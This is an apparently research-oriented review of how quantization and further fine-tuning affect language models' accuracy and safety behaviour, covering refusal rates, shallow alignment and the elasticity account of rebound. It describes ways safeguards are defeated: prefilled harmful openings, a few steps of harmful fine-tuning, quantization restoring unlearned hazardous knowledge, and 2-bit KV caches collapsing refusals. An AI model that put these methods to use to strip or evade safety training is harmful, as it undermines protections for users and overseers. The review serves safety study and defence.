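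Developers can also reduce sharpness directly. In an experiment by Watts and colleagues on OLMo-2-1B, doing so cut the benchmark accuracy lost to 4-bit quantization by 40%.

### How much of the effect is training length?

The evidence for an effect of size is stronger. In both formulas, the larger of two models trained on the same text loses less to quantization, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues do not dispute this. Size alone would make quantization damage the 2B model 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as the 7B model.

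The effect of training length is much less certain. Ouyang and colleagues' mid-run Pythia checkpoints have the same problem as the OLMo-1B checkpoints. Later checkpoints had been trained on more text but also had a lower learning rate, and the formula attributes the effect of both to text, so it probably overestimates the effect of text. None of the checkpoints had finished its training schedule, so the formula may also underestimate the damage to finished models.

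They suggest that the trend depends on how far the weights move from one checkpoint to the next. Early in training the weights move a lot, so the model must work reasonably well across a range of values. Later they hardly move, so that range is narrower and rounding pushes them outside it. But how far the weights move also depends on the learning rate, so this explanation fits the rival account just as well.

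Kumar and colleagues' runs avoid the checkpoint problem because each completed its learning-rate schedule. But a cosine schedule lengthens with the run, so their longer runs spent more steps at low learning rates. They repeated the test on their 30M model with a linearly decreasing learning rate, and the damage from quantization still grew with the amount of training text. A linear schedule also lengthens with the run, so this check does not rule out the extra steps at low learning rates as the cause.

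Training length probably still has some effect. In Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' 160M model, error rose slightly even at a constant learning rate, and in their 70M model it grew with more training text even under the better schedule. The controlled runs of the 160M model stopped at about 625 tokens per parameter, slightly below the example 2B model's 690 and far below the ratios of many released small models. SmolLM3 reached more than 3,000 tokens per parameter before its learning rate fell, with little change in error, but this is only one run.

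For the example pair, the ratio of damage is therefore likely to be between about 1.5, if both models have the same short decay phase, and nearly 5, if the decay phase scales with the length of each run. Differences in peak learning rate could raise or lower the ratio.

All these estimates are for base models, but most people quantize a model after instruction tuning and safety training. In SmolLM3, training to handle longer texts reduced the 3-bit error, further training on reasoning raised it sharply, and instruction tuning and preference training then lowered it again. The released model, a mixture of two sets of weights, was more robust to quantization than either set. Two models with equal quantization error after pretraining may therefore have different errors by the time they are released.

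### Training with the rounding included

Quantization-aware training simulates low precision while the model learns. The training program keeps the weights in full precision but rounds them each time it calculates the loss, so the model can adapt to the rounding error.

Rounding complicates this because it makes the true gradient zero. In the earlier example, weights of 0.14 and 0.141 both round to 0.12, so a tiny change in the weight has no effect on the loss and the weight would never move. The usual solution is to calculate the gradient at the rounded weight and apply it to the full-precision weight. After enough steps, the full-precision weight may pass 0.15 and round to 0.18 instead.

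Chen and colleagues ran 268 experiments with this method, mostly on models of 74 to 595 million parameters trained on 10 to 100 billion tokens. They compared each model with one trained normally on the same text. With 4-bit weights, the remaining error still grew with the amount of training text, but with an exponent of 0.16, about a third of the value for post-training quantization. The error fell with model size, with an exponent of 0.36.

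By their formula, the 2B model's error would be 2.3 times the 7B model's, but both errors are small, at about 0.021 and 0.009 for groups of 128 weights. The gap of 0.01 is about a tenth of the one that Ouyang and colleagues' formula predicts for 4-bit post-training quantization. The two estimates come from different models and data, and both extrapolate, but because they differ tenfold, the first gap would probably still be smaller even if either estimate were well off.

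Some systems also round the activations, the intermediate values that pass between layers. This increases the total error but makes it less dependent on training length. With both weights and activations at 4 bits, Chen and colleagues' formula gives a ratio of 1.6.

Developers normally train at full precision first and add the rounding later. Dremov, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training*, asked how much of the training text to reserve for that second phase. They trained models of 86 million to 2.2 billion parameters and found that the best share rises with S, the number of training tokens per byte of quantized weights:

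best share = e^(−6.73 / ln S)

At 4 bits, each weight is half a byte, so S is 40 for the 7B model and 1,400 for the 2B model. The best share of training to spend adapting to low precision is about 16% for the 7B model and 40% for the 2B model, or 23 billion and 550 billion tokens. The overtrained model therefore needs far more adaptation, though the formula's typical error is about nine percentage points. With enough adaptation, the 4-bit models that Dremov and colleagues trained came close to full-precision models trained on the same total amount of text.

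They reject the form of Chen and colleagues' formula because its error term grows without limit and must eventually outweigh the gains from more text. Their own formula always predicts a lower loss when either phase gets longer. They chose this form partly because they expected more training to help, so the formula's prediction is not independent evidence that quantization-aware training rules out catastrophic overtraining. At the training lengths in these experiments, both formulas predict a small remaining error at 4 bits.

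Dremov and colleagues also combined the rounding phase with the learning rate decay instead of finishing the decay first, which gave better accuracy for the same number of tokens. If decay lets the weights settle into a sharp region, it makes sense to apply the rounding while they settle.

### Models released in low precision

Google trained compressed versions of its small Gemma 4 models in this way. Counathe and colleagues made their own 4-bit version of one of these models, Gemma 4 E4B, choosing the rounding at each step to increase the loss as little as possible. After distillation on about 600 million tokens, their version averaged 1.8 points higher than Google's on benchmarks. Google's version was therefore less accurate than a 4-bit model can be, though perhaps not by much.

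This result also suggests that adapting a finished model can take much less text than Dremov and colleagues' shares imply, at least when the full-precision original is the teacher. It provides little evidence about the effect of overtraining, because Counathe and colleagues did not compare models with different training lengths.

Quantization-aware training probably makes the difference within a matched pair small at 4 bits, but only for people who use a version trained this way. Many outsiders apply post-training quantization to the ordinary release instead. Counathe and colleagues consider this practice increasingly risky with newer models, partly because rounding errors can build up over long chains of reasoning. At 8 bits, either method loses almost no accuracy. Below 4 bits, even quantization-aware training leaves a noticeable loss.

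A comparison at equal precision hides a benefit of compressing the larger model. At 4 bits, the 7B model's weights take up about 3.5 gigabytes, less than the 4 gigabytes that the 2B model needs at 16 bits. Text generation speed depends mainly on how much weight data the processor has to read, so the two should run at similar speeds. By Ouyang and colleagues' formula, this compression would raise the 7B model's loss by only about 0.035. The 2B model is substantially smaller and faster only if its developer or user compresses it too, which would raise its loss by more than the 7B model's.

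## Safety behaviour after quantization

In the example pair, 4-bit quantization probably costs the small overtrained model more accuracy than the large undertrained one. It is tempting to infer that the small model also loses more of its safeguards. That inference rests on two premises:

1. At the same precision, an overtrained model loses more accuracy than an equally capable undertrained one.
2. The more accuracy a model loses, the more of its refusals it loses.

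The evidence for the first is fairly good, though it supports an effect of small model size better than one of long training. The second has held up poorly in recent tests, at least at 8 and 4 bits.

### Does lost accuracy mean lost refusals?

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their quantized versions. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B's loss on harmless replies rose by only 0.038, the smallest rise of the three, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around a model's refusals) fell from 45.0% to 34.8% because it refused more often. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

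Quantization had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-3B in a different test, which supplied the first few words of a compliant reply and let the model continue. The 4-bit version produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. Another 4-bit format raised the model's loss almost twice as much as the first but left its behaviour unchanged.

Kaya then added random errors as large as the rounding errors to the weights. Six random versions of each of these two models shifted by up to several points in either direction, and the average shift was close to zero. Scaling the real rounding error up or down changed behaviour roughly in proportion. Half the real error cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by 5.8 points but raised its loss by only 0.005.

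If rounding can increase refusals as well as reduce them, a more sensitive model may be less predictable after quantization without being less safe on average. However, six random versions of two models is a small sample.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, text quality improved or fell by no more than 2 points while the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. The worst was Llama-3.2-1B quantized with GPTQ, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) also found that how well a model kept its accuracy did not predict how well it kept its refusals. Qwen2.5-7B kept its medical knowledge best at 4 bits, but not its refusals of harmful medical requests.

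### Mild quantization: 8 and 4 bits

Most studies find little change in safety behaviour at 8 bits. Kaya found no significant shift after correcting for multiple tests. In Kadadekar's study, which used another language model to judge refusals, no 8-bit version's refusal rate changed by more than 2.6 points. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and found slightly more refusals on average.

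*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. (This is not the team behind the formula for quantization-aware training.) When its output words were sampled fairly randomly, Llama-2-7B complied with 29.8% of harmful requests before quantization, 35.5% after AWQ quantized it to 8 bits and 37.1% after AWQ quantized it to 4 bits.

Quantizing to 4 bits has a small average effect on safety behaviour, but some models change a lot. Abbas and colleagues used human labels to correct their automatic classifiers and estimated that harmful compliance rose from 28.0% to 30.6%. A keyword detector recorded a 4.7-point fall in refusals, about 1.1 points of which were detection errors. The corrected estimate is valid only if the classifiers' errors do not depend on the model's numerical precision, and there were too few human labels to confirm this.

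*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found that 4-bit quantization left attack success (the share of attacks that get a harmful answer) unchanged or lower in seven of nine models. It rose clearly only in SmolLM3-3B, from 18.5% to 36.0%, and that model had the weakest safeguards before quantization.

The quantization method seems to matter at least as much as the model. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) found that QUIK left Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe answers at 93% but cut Mistral-7B's from 85% to 76%. AWQ did more harm to Llama and less to Mistral. Similarly, Llama-3.2-1B lost most of its refusals under GPTQ in Kadadekar's study but almost none under a different 4-bit format in Abbas and colleagues' tests. *Fine-Tuning, Quantization,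 and LLMs* (2024) had already reported that quantization could make jailbreaks either more or less likely to succeed.

### Extreme quantization: 3 and 2 bits

The second premise is better supported below 4 bits, because quantization starts to damage model behaviour in general at that point. In *Q-resafe*, attack success against Llama-2-7B under AWQ rose from 17.4% at 4 bits to 29.5% at 3 bits and 38.6% at 2 bits.

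In a study by Kharinaev and colleagues, human raters judged 7.4% of the original Llama-3.1-8B's answers unsafe, compared with 13.5% for a 2-bit version. Gibberish and other errors rose from 0.7% to 6.3%, a sign of general breakdown. The quantization method again made a difference, as a 2-bit version made with AQLM gave safe answers more often (89.0%) than a 4-bit version made with QuIP# (84.4%).

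Quantizing the KV cache, which stores intermediate values for earlier tokens, can also sharply reduce refusals, even if the weights are unchanged. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-9B refused 73.1% of harmful requests with a 4-bit cache, 71.6% with 3 bits and 13.4% with 2 bits.

In the example pair, quantizing the weights to 3 bits should raise the 2B model's loss far more than the 7B model's, so the 2B model would probably lose its safeguards first, along with much of its general ability. Kaya also cites work by Park and colleagues in which safety failures at 2 bits occurred mostly in the smallest models.

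### Is there a pattern with overtraining?

None of these experiments varied the length of pretraining. The best available check is to compare the results with each model's tokens per parameter, calculated from its developer's published token count and its nominal size. Abbas and colleagues used the same 4-bit format and the same harmful requests for every model, so their results are the easiest to compare.

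| Model | Tokens per parameter | Change in refusals at 4 bits (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 2,000 | −6.2 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2,700 | +1.2 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 6,500 | −18.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9,000 | −0.4 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 11,000 | −9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12,000 | −0.8 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 15,000 | −4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36,000 | +1.0 |

There is no visible pattern between tokens per parameter and refusals lost after quantization. The rank correlation is about −0.2, which means very little with eight models. Model family seems to matter more. All three SmolLM2 models lost refusals, and the least overtrained of them lost the most.

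Two further studies measured trustworthiness, which is broader than refusal. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) averaged scores for ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that AWQ preserved Llama-2-13B's robustness to misleading text at 4 bits, while GPTQ did not. The next table puts selected 4-bit results from these and the earlier studies on a common scale, where a minus sign means less safe or less trustworthy.

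| Model | Tokens per parameter | Study | Method | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 150 | Lu and colleagues | GPTQ | More than −10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 290 | *Q-resafe* | AWQ | −7.3 |
| Phi-2 | 520 | Kadadekar | GPTQ | −55.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 860 | *Q-resafe* | AWQ | −5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,900 | Kharinaev and colleagues | AWQ | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,600 | Lin and colleagues | AWQ | −0.4 |
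| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,000 | Kaya | Simple rounding | +10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,000 | Kadadekar | GPTQ | −20.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 3,700 | Prasad and Pal | AWQ | −17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6,000 | Kaya | Simple rounding | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9,000 | Kaya | Simple rounding | −3.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9,000 | Kadadekar | GPTQ | −68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36,000 | Lin and colleagues | AWQ | −4.3 |

Llama-3.2-3B became safer in one study and much less safe in another, so differences between methods and tests could easily hide an effect of overtraining. Changes in safety across Kaya's three models follow tokens per parameter on jailbreak prompts, but not in the test with supplied opening words. Phi-2, one of the least overtrained models here, had the second-largest loss of safety.

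These data could not settle the question even if they showed a pattern, because all the models were trained well above 20 tokens per parameter and differ in size, safety training and much else. Lin and colleagues' Qwen2.5 models come closest to a controlled series, with about the same amount of pretraining text at every size. The smallest lost the most under AWQ, as the argument predicts, but its score improved by 1.8 points under GPTQ. A proper test would involve pretraining models of one size for different lengths, giving them the same safety training, and then quantizing them all.

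Lin and colleagues also recommend quantizing a larger model rather than using a smaller one at full precision. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 63 to 64% at 4 bits, while four models of about half a billion parameters scored 45 to 52%. But the advantage depends on which larger model is used, since Qwen2.5-3B and 7B scored only about 55% even at full precision, mainly because of low fairness scores.

### How quantization restores forgotten knowledge

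Developers sometimes train a finished model to forget particular material, such as copyrighted text or hazardous information. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that quantization can restore the forgotten material. Models trained to forget while staying useful retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision, but 83% after 4-bit quantization.

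*QUAIL* (2026) explains this by the size of the rounding steps. If unlearning moves a weight by less than half a step, the old and new values will often round to the same number. In the earlier 4-bit example, the step was 0.06 and a weight of 0.14 rounded to 0.12. If unlearning had first raised that weight to 0.145, it would still have rounded to 0.12. At 8 bits the step would be about 0.003, small enough for the two values to round to different numbers.

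The update still changes some weights after rounding. If the weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, a change of 0.005 moves about one in twelve across a boundary, and each of those changes by 0.06. The quantized model therefore gets a few changes that are far too large instead of many small ones.

Larger weight updates survive quantization better. Raising the learning rate during unlearning helped prevent quantization from restoring the unlearned knowledge, but it could also make the model less capable. *KUDA* (2026) describes another unlearning method whose effects largely held at 8 and 4 bits, although the model was somewhat less useful at 4 bits.

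### Could rounding erase safety training?

Safety training also changes a pretrained model's weights, so small changes could disappear in the same way. *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* (2024) shows that compressing only the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights weakened the effects of harmful fine-tuning. But ordinary quantization rounds the finished weights, so this evidence is indirect.

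Rounding seems unlikely to erase safety training wholesale, though it may still remove small parts of it. Wholesale erasure should make 4-bit models consistently more compliant. Abbas and colleagues' average result is consistent with a weak tendency of this kind, but Kaya's Llama model became less compliant. Kadadekar also measured the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal activations that controls whether it refuses. This direction hardly changed in any GPTQ or AWQ version, including those that lost most of their refusals.

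Overtraining might make such losses more likely. If long-trained models need a lower learning rate in safety training, as some did in ordinary fine-tuning, their safety updates would be smaller and rounding would erase more of them. This is only a conjecture, but researchers could test it by comparing the rounded weights before and after safety training.

### Keeping safeguards intact

Using 8 bits is the simplest precaution if there is enough memory. Kaya recommends comparing every 4-bit version with its original, because neither the number of bits nor the rise in loss predicted which versions would change.

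Developers can also restore safety after quantization. The *Q-resafe* method gives the same prompts to the original and quantized models, then trains the quantized one to prefer the original's replies. It updates only the weights that most affect the model's responses. In a 4-bit Llama-2-7B, updating the most important 60% of weights reduced attack success from 42.2% to 1.8%. Updating all the weights reduced it to 1.6% but took nearly twice as long, while updating only 20% left it at 13.9%. At 2 bits, attack success was still 12.4% after retraining.

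Other methods are designed to preserve safety during quantization. *Q-realign* (2026) adjusts the quantization of a fine-tuned model so that harmless requests produce nearly the same internal activations as before, while harmful ones produce clearly different activations. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) describes a transformation applied before quantization that helps preserve safeguards when both weights and activations are quantized to 4 bits.

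Quantization-aware training greatly reduces the loss of accuracy, but it does not necessarily preserve refusals. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 0.3% to 16.9% after 4-bit quantization-aware training on harmless conversations. It rose almost as much at 8 bits, to 15.1%, so the extra training probably caused more of the increase than the rounding did.

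## Why further training undoes safety training

A few hundred training examples can remove most of a chat model's refusals, and even harmless examples can weaken them. Researchers have two main explanations. One is that safety training changes little more than the first few words of an answer, so there is little to undo. The other is that a model tends to return to what it learned in pretraining, because it learned that from far more text. Only the second has been linked to model size and training length, and it doesn't clearly predict how a large undertrained model and a small overtrained one of equal capability would differ.

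### Refusals a few tokens deep

Safety-trained models start their refusals in very similar ways. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that 96% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to 330 harmful instructions began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers also tested base models, which had received no safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, and the base version of Gemma-7B to 85.4%. When the researchers began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", those rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal, once begun, usually continues.

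Safety training can therefore succeed just by making the model likely to begin a refusal. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. To test whether this happens in real models, they compared chat models with their base versions on prewritten harmful answers, measuring the KL divergence between their predictions at each token. KL divergence is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities differ more. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer has begun, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. As the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer's opening, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

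Fine-tuning quickly removes this shallow protection. The team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples in batches of 64. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, when the model had seen each example about four times. The gradients, and the changes they caused, were largest at the first few tokens of the answer.

### Why later tokens learn so little

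Qi and colleagues point out that ordinary safety training gives a model no practice in stopping halfway through a harmful answer. People don't write example answers that start to help with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is graded on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for the grader to penalise.

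Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that a model learns little from a token it already expects. Supervised training pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.95 for a surprising token with p = 0.05, but only 0.01 for a predictable one with p = 0.99. Their proof assumes that p comes close to 1 once a refusal has begun. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, p averaged only around 0.5, so the later tokens of a refusal should still receive a fair amount of training. The effect is probably real but weaker than in the proof.

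*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for training that penalises harmful answers. The training signal at each position depends on how much the token chosen there changes the expected harm of the whole answer. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are harmful and the first token determines which ones. The first token then accounts for all of the variance in harm, which is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the later tokens get no signal, however long the training lasts. Young concludes that shallow safeguards are the best solution to the usual training objective rather than a sign of careless training.

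To remedy this, Young proposes changing the objective to reward the model for returning to a refusal after a harmful opening. In the simplest case, this adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovery. If the base model would recover 1% of the time, adding 5 to the log-odds raises this to 60%. Qi and colleagues had already trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made the models more robust.

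Other measurements suggest that the later tokens do change, though not enough. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found that the divergence between the chat and base versions of Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. The tokens that the base model still preferred most were largely punctuation and formatting. Penalising such tokens during generation cut the success rate from 47.5% to 0.2% for an attack that supplied four harmful opening tokens. Because this penalty pushes the model away from its base version at every position, the result is better evidence that later positions matter than that punctuation does.

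In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) identified the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most in Qwen2.5-7B, including "I", "cannot" and "but". Making these tokens more likely cut harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for random tokens had almost no effect. The 50 tokens are therefore enough to produce a refusal, but the model can often avoid harm without them, since banning them raised harmful answers only to 41.5%. During fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples, the model's confidence in these tokens fell along with its safety.

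The training method also affects how shallow safety training is. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages made models suppress unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100 as standard preference training did. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that safety training based on reasoning kept the divergence from the base model high throughout the answer.

None of these studies varied pretraining length. Lyu and colleagues' argument depends on how confidently the base model continues a refusal, and two models with equal pretraining loss are about equally confident on ordinary text. If both models received the same safety training, there is no obvious reason for one to have shallower safeguards than the other.

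### The elasticity account

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain the fragility of safeguards by the amount of text behind them. Pretraining may use trillions of tokens and safety training only millions. They argue that further training disturbs what the model learned from the small dataset far more than what it learned from the large one. They call this elasticity and divide it into two effects:

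- Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour when someone trains it to behave differently.
- Rebound is the fast return of a safety-trained model towards its pretraining behaviour when someone trains it in the opposite direction. The more safety training the model has had, the faster it returns.

The theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A token that the model predicts with probability 1/2 takes one bit to store, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Better predictions therefore make the stored text shorter, so the compression rate measures the same thing as the loss.

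Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the safety data and D₃ the data used for further training, with |D| for the size of a dataset. The theorem uses two ratios, k = |D₁| / |D₂|, which is very large, and l = |D₃| / |D₂|, which is small. If γ₁ and γ₂ are the model's normalised compression rates on the pretraining and safety data, then

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". In words, as the amount of new data grows, the compression rate changes about k times as fast on the safety data as on the pretraining data.

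Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force F acts on both springs, and each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. The size of the dataset takes the place of stiffness, and the change in the model's fit to that dataset, ΔD_KL, takes the place of the stretch:

F ∝ |D₁| × ΔD_KL,₁ = |D₂| × ΔD_KL,₂

If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large as the safety set, its spring is 10,000 times as stiff, so the same force stretches the safety spring 10,000 times as far. By this analogy, a little further training should remove the safeguards and leave the model's general abilities almost unchanged.

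If both models used the same safety set of 14 million tokens, k would be 10,000 for the example 7B model and 100,000 for the 2B model, which trained on ten times as much text. The contrast between lost safeguards and retained abilities should therefore be ten times as great in the 2B model.

### Experiments on resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested resistance by fine-tuning three Llama models and saving each at three points. Each checkpoint answered new prompts, and the researchers then trained it on another checkpoint's answers. Forward training moved an earlier checkpoint towards a later one, and inverse training did the reverse. The table gives the training losses for the first and last checkpoints, using general instructions (Alpaca) and safety data (BeaverTails).

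| Model | Alpaca, forward | Alpaca, inverse | BeaverTails, forward | BeaverTails, inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.235 | 0.167 | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.235 | 0.184 | 0.261 | 0.246 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.271 | 0.228 |

Inverse training had the lower loss here and in all 27 comparisons the team made, though some gaps were tiny. But the two directions train on different answers, and an early checkpoint's answers may simply be easier to predict. The gaps also don't vary consistently with model size or training length. On the safety data, the gap was smallest for Llama2-7B and largest for Llama3-8B, but on Alpaca the order was reversed.

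To test rebound, the researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They repeated the test with positive film reviews followed by negative ones. Models trained on more safe answers or positive reviews scored higher at first, but their scores then fell faster and ended up lower. The decline was steep and then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the model nearing its pretraining behaviour. On the film reviews, the pattern was similar with preference training, and also when the negative reviews came first.

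Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost their safe behaviour faster at first and then declined more slowly. Checkpoints of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, showed the same pattern as pretraining increased from 2.0 to 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. Both trends appeared with both the safety data and the film reviews.

### Problems with the theorem

The theorem offers less support for these results than it seems to. Ji and colleagues define the normalised rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher value means better compression, but they describe a lower value as better. Under the theorem, both normalised rates rise as new data is added. By the formula, this would mean that further training improves the model's fit to the safety data, the opposite of rebound.

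The proof also relies on an approximation that is too rough. To find the change for the pretraining data, it subtracts two nearly equal quantities after simplifying one of them, and the error is as large as the difference. Without that simplification, their expressions give, at the point where the new data is first added,

k × dγ₁/dl + dγ₂/dl = 0

The safety data's rate still changes k times as much as the pretraining data's, so the change is still inversely related to dataset size. But the two rates move in opposite directions, so they don't behave like two springs stretching together.

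A larger difficulty is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets at once, each weighted by its size. Developers train on them in sequence, and the most recent data influences the model far more than its share of the total would suggest. Otherwise, a safety set 10,000 times smaller than the pretraining set could hardly change the model's behaviour.

The theorem also doesn't directly show whether more pretraining speeds up the loss of safeguards, because it gives only the ratio between two changes. In the proof, the change for the safety data is roughly proportional to 1/k, so ten times as much pretraining text would make it about ten times smaller. Model size doesn't appear in the result and enters only through an assumption that larger models can capture longer sequences.

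Ji and colleagues also assume that the probabilities of different responses follow a Pareto distribution (a few responses are very common and most are rare) with the same parameters for every dataset. They name this assumption as their main theoretical limitation. They also say that cost prevented them from testing elasticity systematically across all of pretraining and safety training, and they leave it to future work to quantify the effect of model size.

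### How far the TinyLlama and Qwen results go

The theorem does not firmly support an effect of training length, so the evidence for one comes mainly from TinyLlama. The three checkpoints tested on safety data range only from about 1,800 to 2,700 tokens per parameter, so even the first is heavily overtrained. Another test, which used only film reviews, found the same trend across checkpoints at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens. That tenfold range is close to the difference in training text between the example 7B and 2B models, but even its lowest ratio, about 90 tokens per parameter, is well above the compute-optimal one.

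The checkpoints also come from one training run, so the later ones probably had a lower learning rate, as with OLMo-1B, and this could itself have made them more fragile. The progressive sensitivity that Springer and colleagues describe could produce the TinyLlama trend without any pull towards the pretraining data.

The Qwen comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because larger models in a family are usually more capable too. A more capable model may learn more from the same number of examples. If so, it would become safer during safety training and lose that safety faster during training on unsafe answers. Later TinyLlama checkpoints are probably also more capable than earlier ones, so capability could explain both trends.

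### Replications and rival explanations

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found rebound in newer models. They trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to give safe answers, then trained them on unsafe ones. The models quickly returned to their starting level of safety, regardless of how long the safety training had lasted. This result confirms the basic effect but differs slightly from Ji and colleagues' finding that models with more safety training ended up less safe.

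Bad behaviour was just as easy to reverse. When Huang and colleagues trained models on harmful advice until they misbehaved more widely, a few steps of training on good advice removed most of the misbehaviour. Elasticity predicts this reversal if the pretrained model rarely misbehaved. But the result also fits a simpler explanation, that any behaviour recently learned from a small dataset is easy to reverse.

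Their own theory explains rebound by the variety of a model's answers. In the simplest case, the force that resists further safety training and helps to reverse it is

−S × Σpᵢ² + (1 − S) × Σqᵢ²

where S is the probability of a safe answer, and pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of each possible next token in safe and unsafe answers. A negative value pulls the model away from safety. Suppose a model is safe 90% of the time and its unsafe answers choose equally among ten tokens. If its safe answers always use the same token, the force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If they also choose equally among ten, it is only −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08.

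Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed refusal sentence to replies in ten different styles. At the same level of safety, models trained on the less varied sets lost their safeguards faster, even when the second stage used only harmless instructions. The content of the safety data therefore matters as well as its amount. Their formula doesn't include model size or the amount of pretraining text, although either could affect how training on one example changes the model's answers to others.

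Huang and colleagues also found that rebound does not return a model fully to its pretrained state. In one run, before any safety training, Gemma-2-2B gave the tokens of the safe training answers an average probability of about 25%. After 1,024 steps of safety training and a reversal that returned its behaviour to the starting level, the average was about 35%. Models with a longer first stage of safety training also relearned the safe behaviour faster. Huang and colleagues note that a pull towards the pretraining distribution cannot by itself explain these lasting effects.

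Evidence from harmless fine-tuning supports the elasticity account's claim about the direction in which models move. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 examples from a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions. They compared training on the examples that produced the largest gradients with training on examples near the middle of the range and on a random selection.

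| Model | Examples used | Successful attacks | Divergence from base model | Divergence from original chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Moderate gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
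| Llama-3.1-8B | Moderate gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Before this fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against the Qwen model and 3.2% against the Llama model. The examples with the largest gradients weakened safety the most and left the models closest to their base versions. Many of these examples had much shorter answers than a chat model normally gives. Bach and colleagues also checked whether the gradients pointed back towards the pretrained weights. They found only modest signs of this, all in the last layer, and call the evidence preliminary. Movement towards the base model also does not show that the amount of pretraining text caused that movement.

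### The prediction for a matched pair

If the TinyLlama and Qwen trends both hold for a matched pair, the 2B model's longer training should make it rebound from safety training faster, but so should the 7B model's greater size. Ji and colleagues give no formula for how strongly rebound depends on training length or model size, so their results cannot show which model would rebound faster.

The two trends suggest that tokens per parameter is the wrong measure for this question. Making a model larger without adding training text lowers that ratio, yet the larger models in the Qwen comparison rebounded faster.

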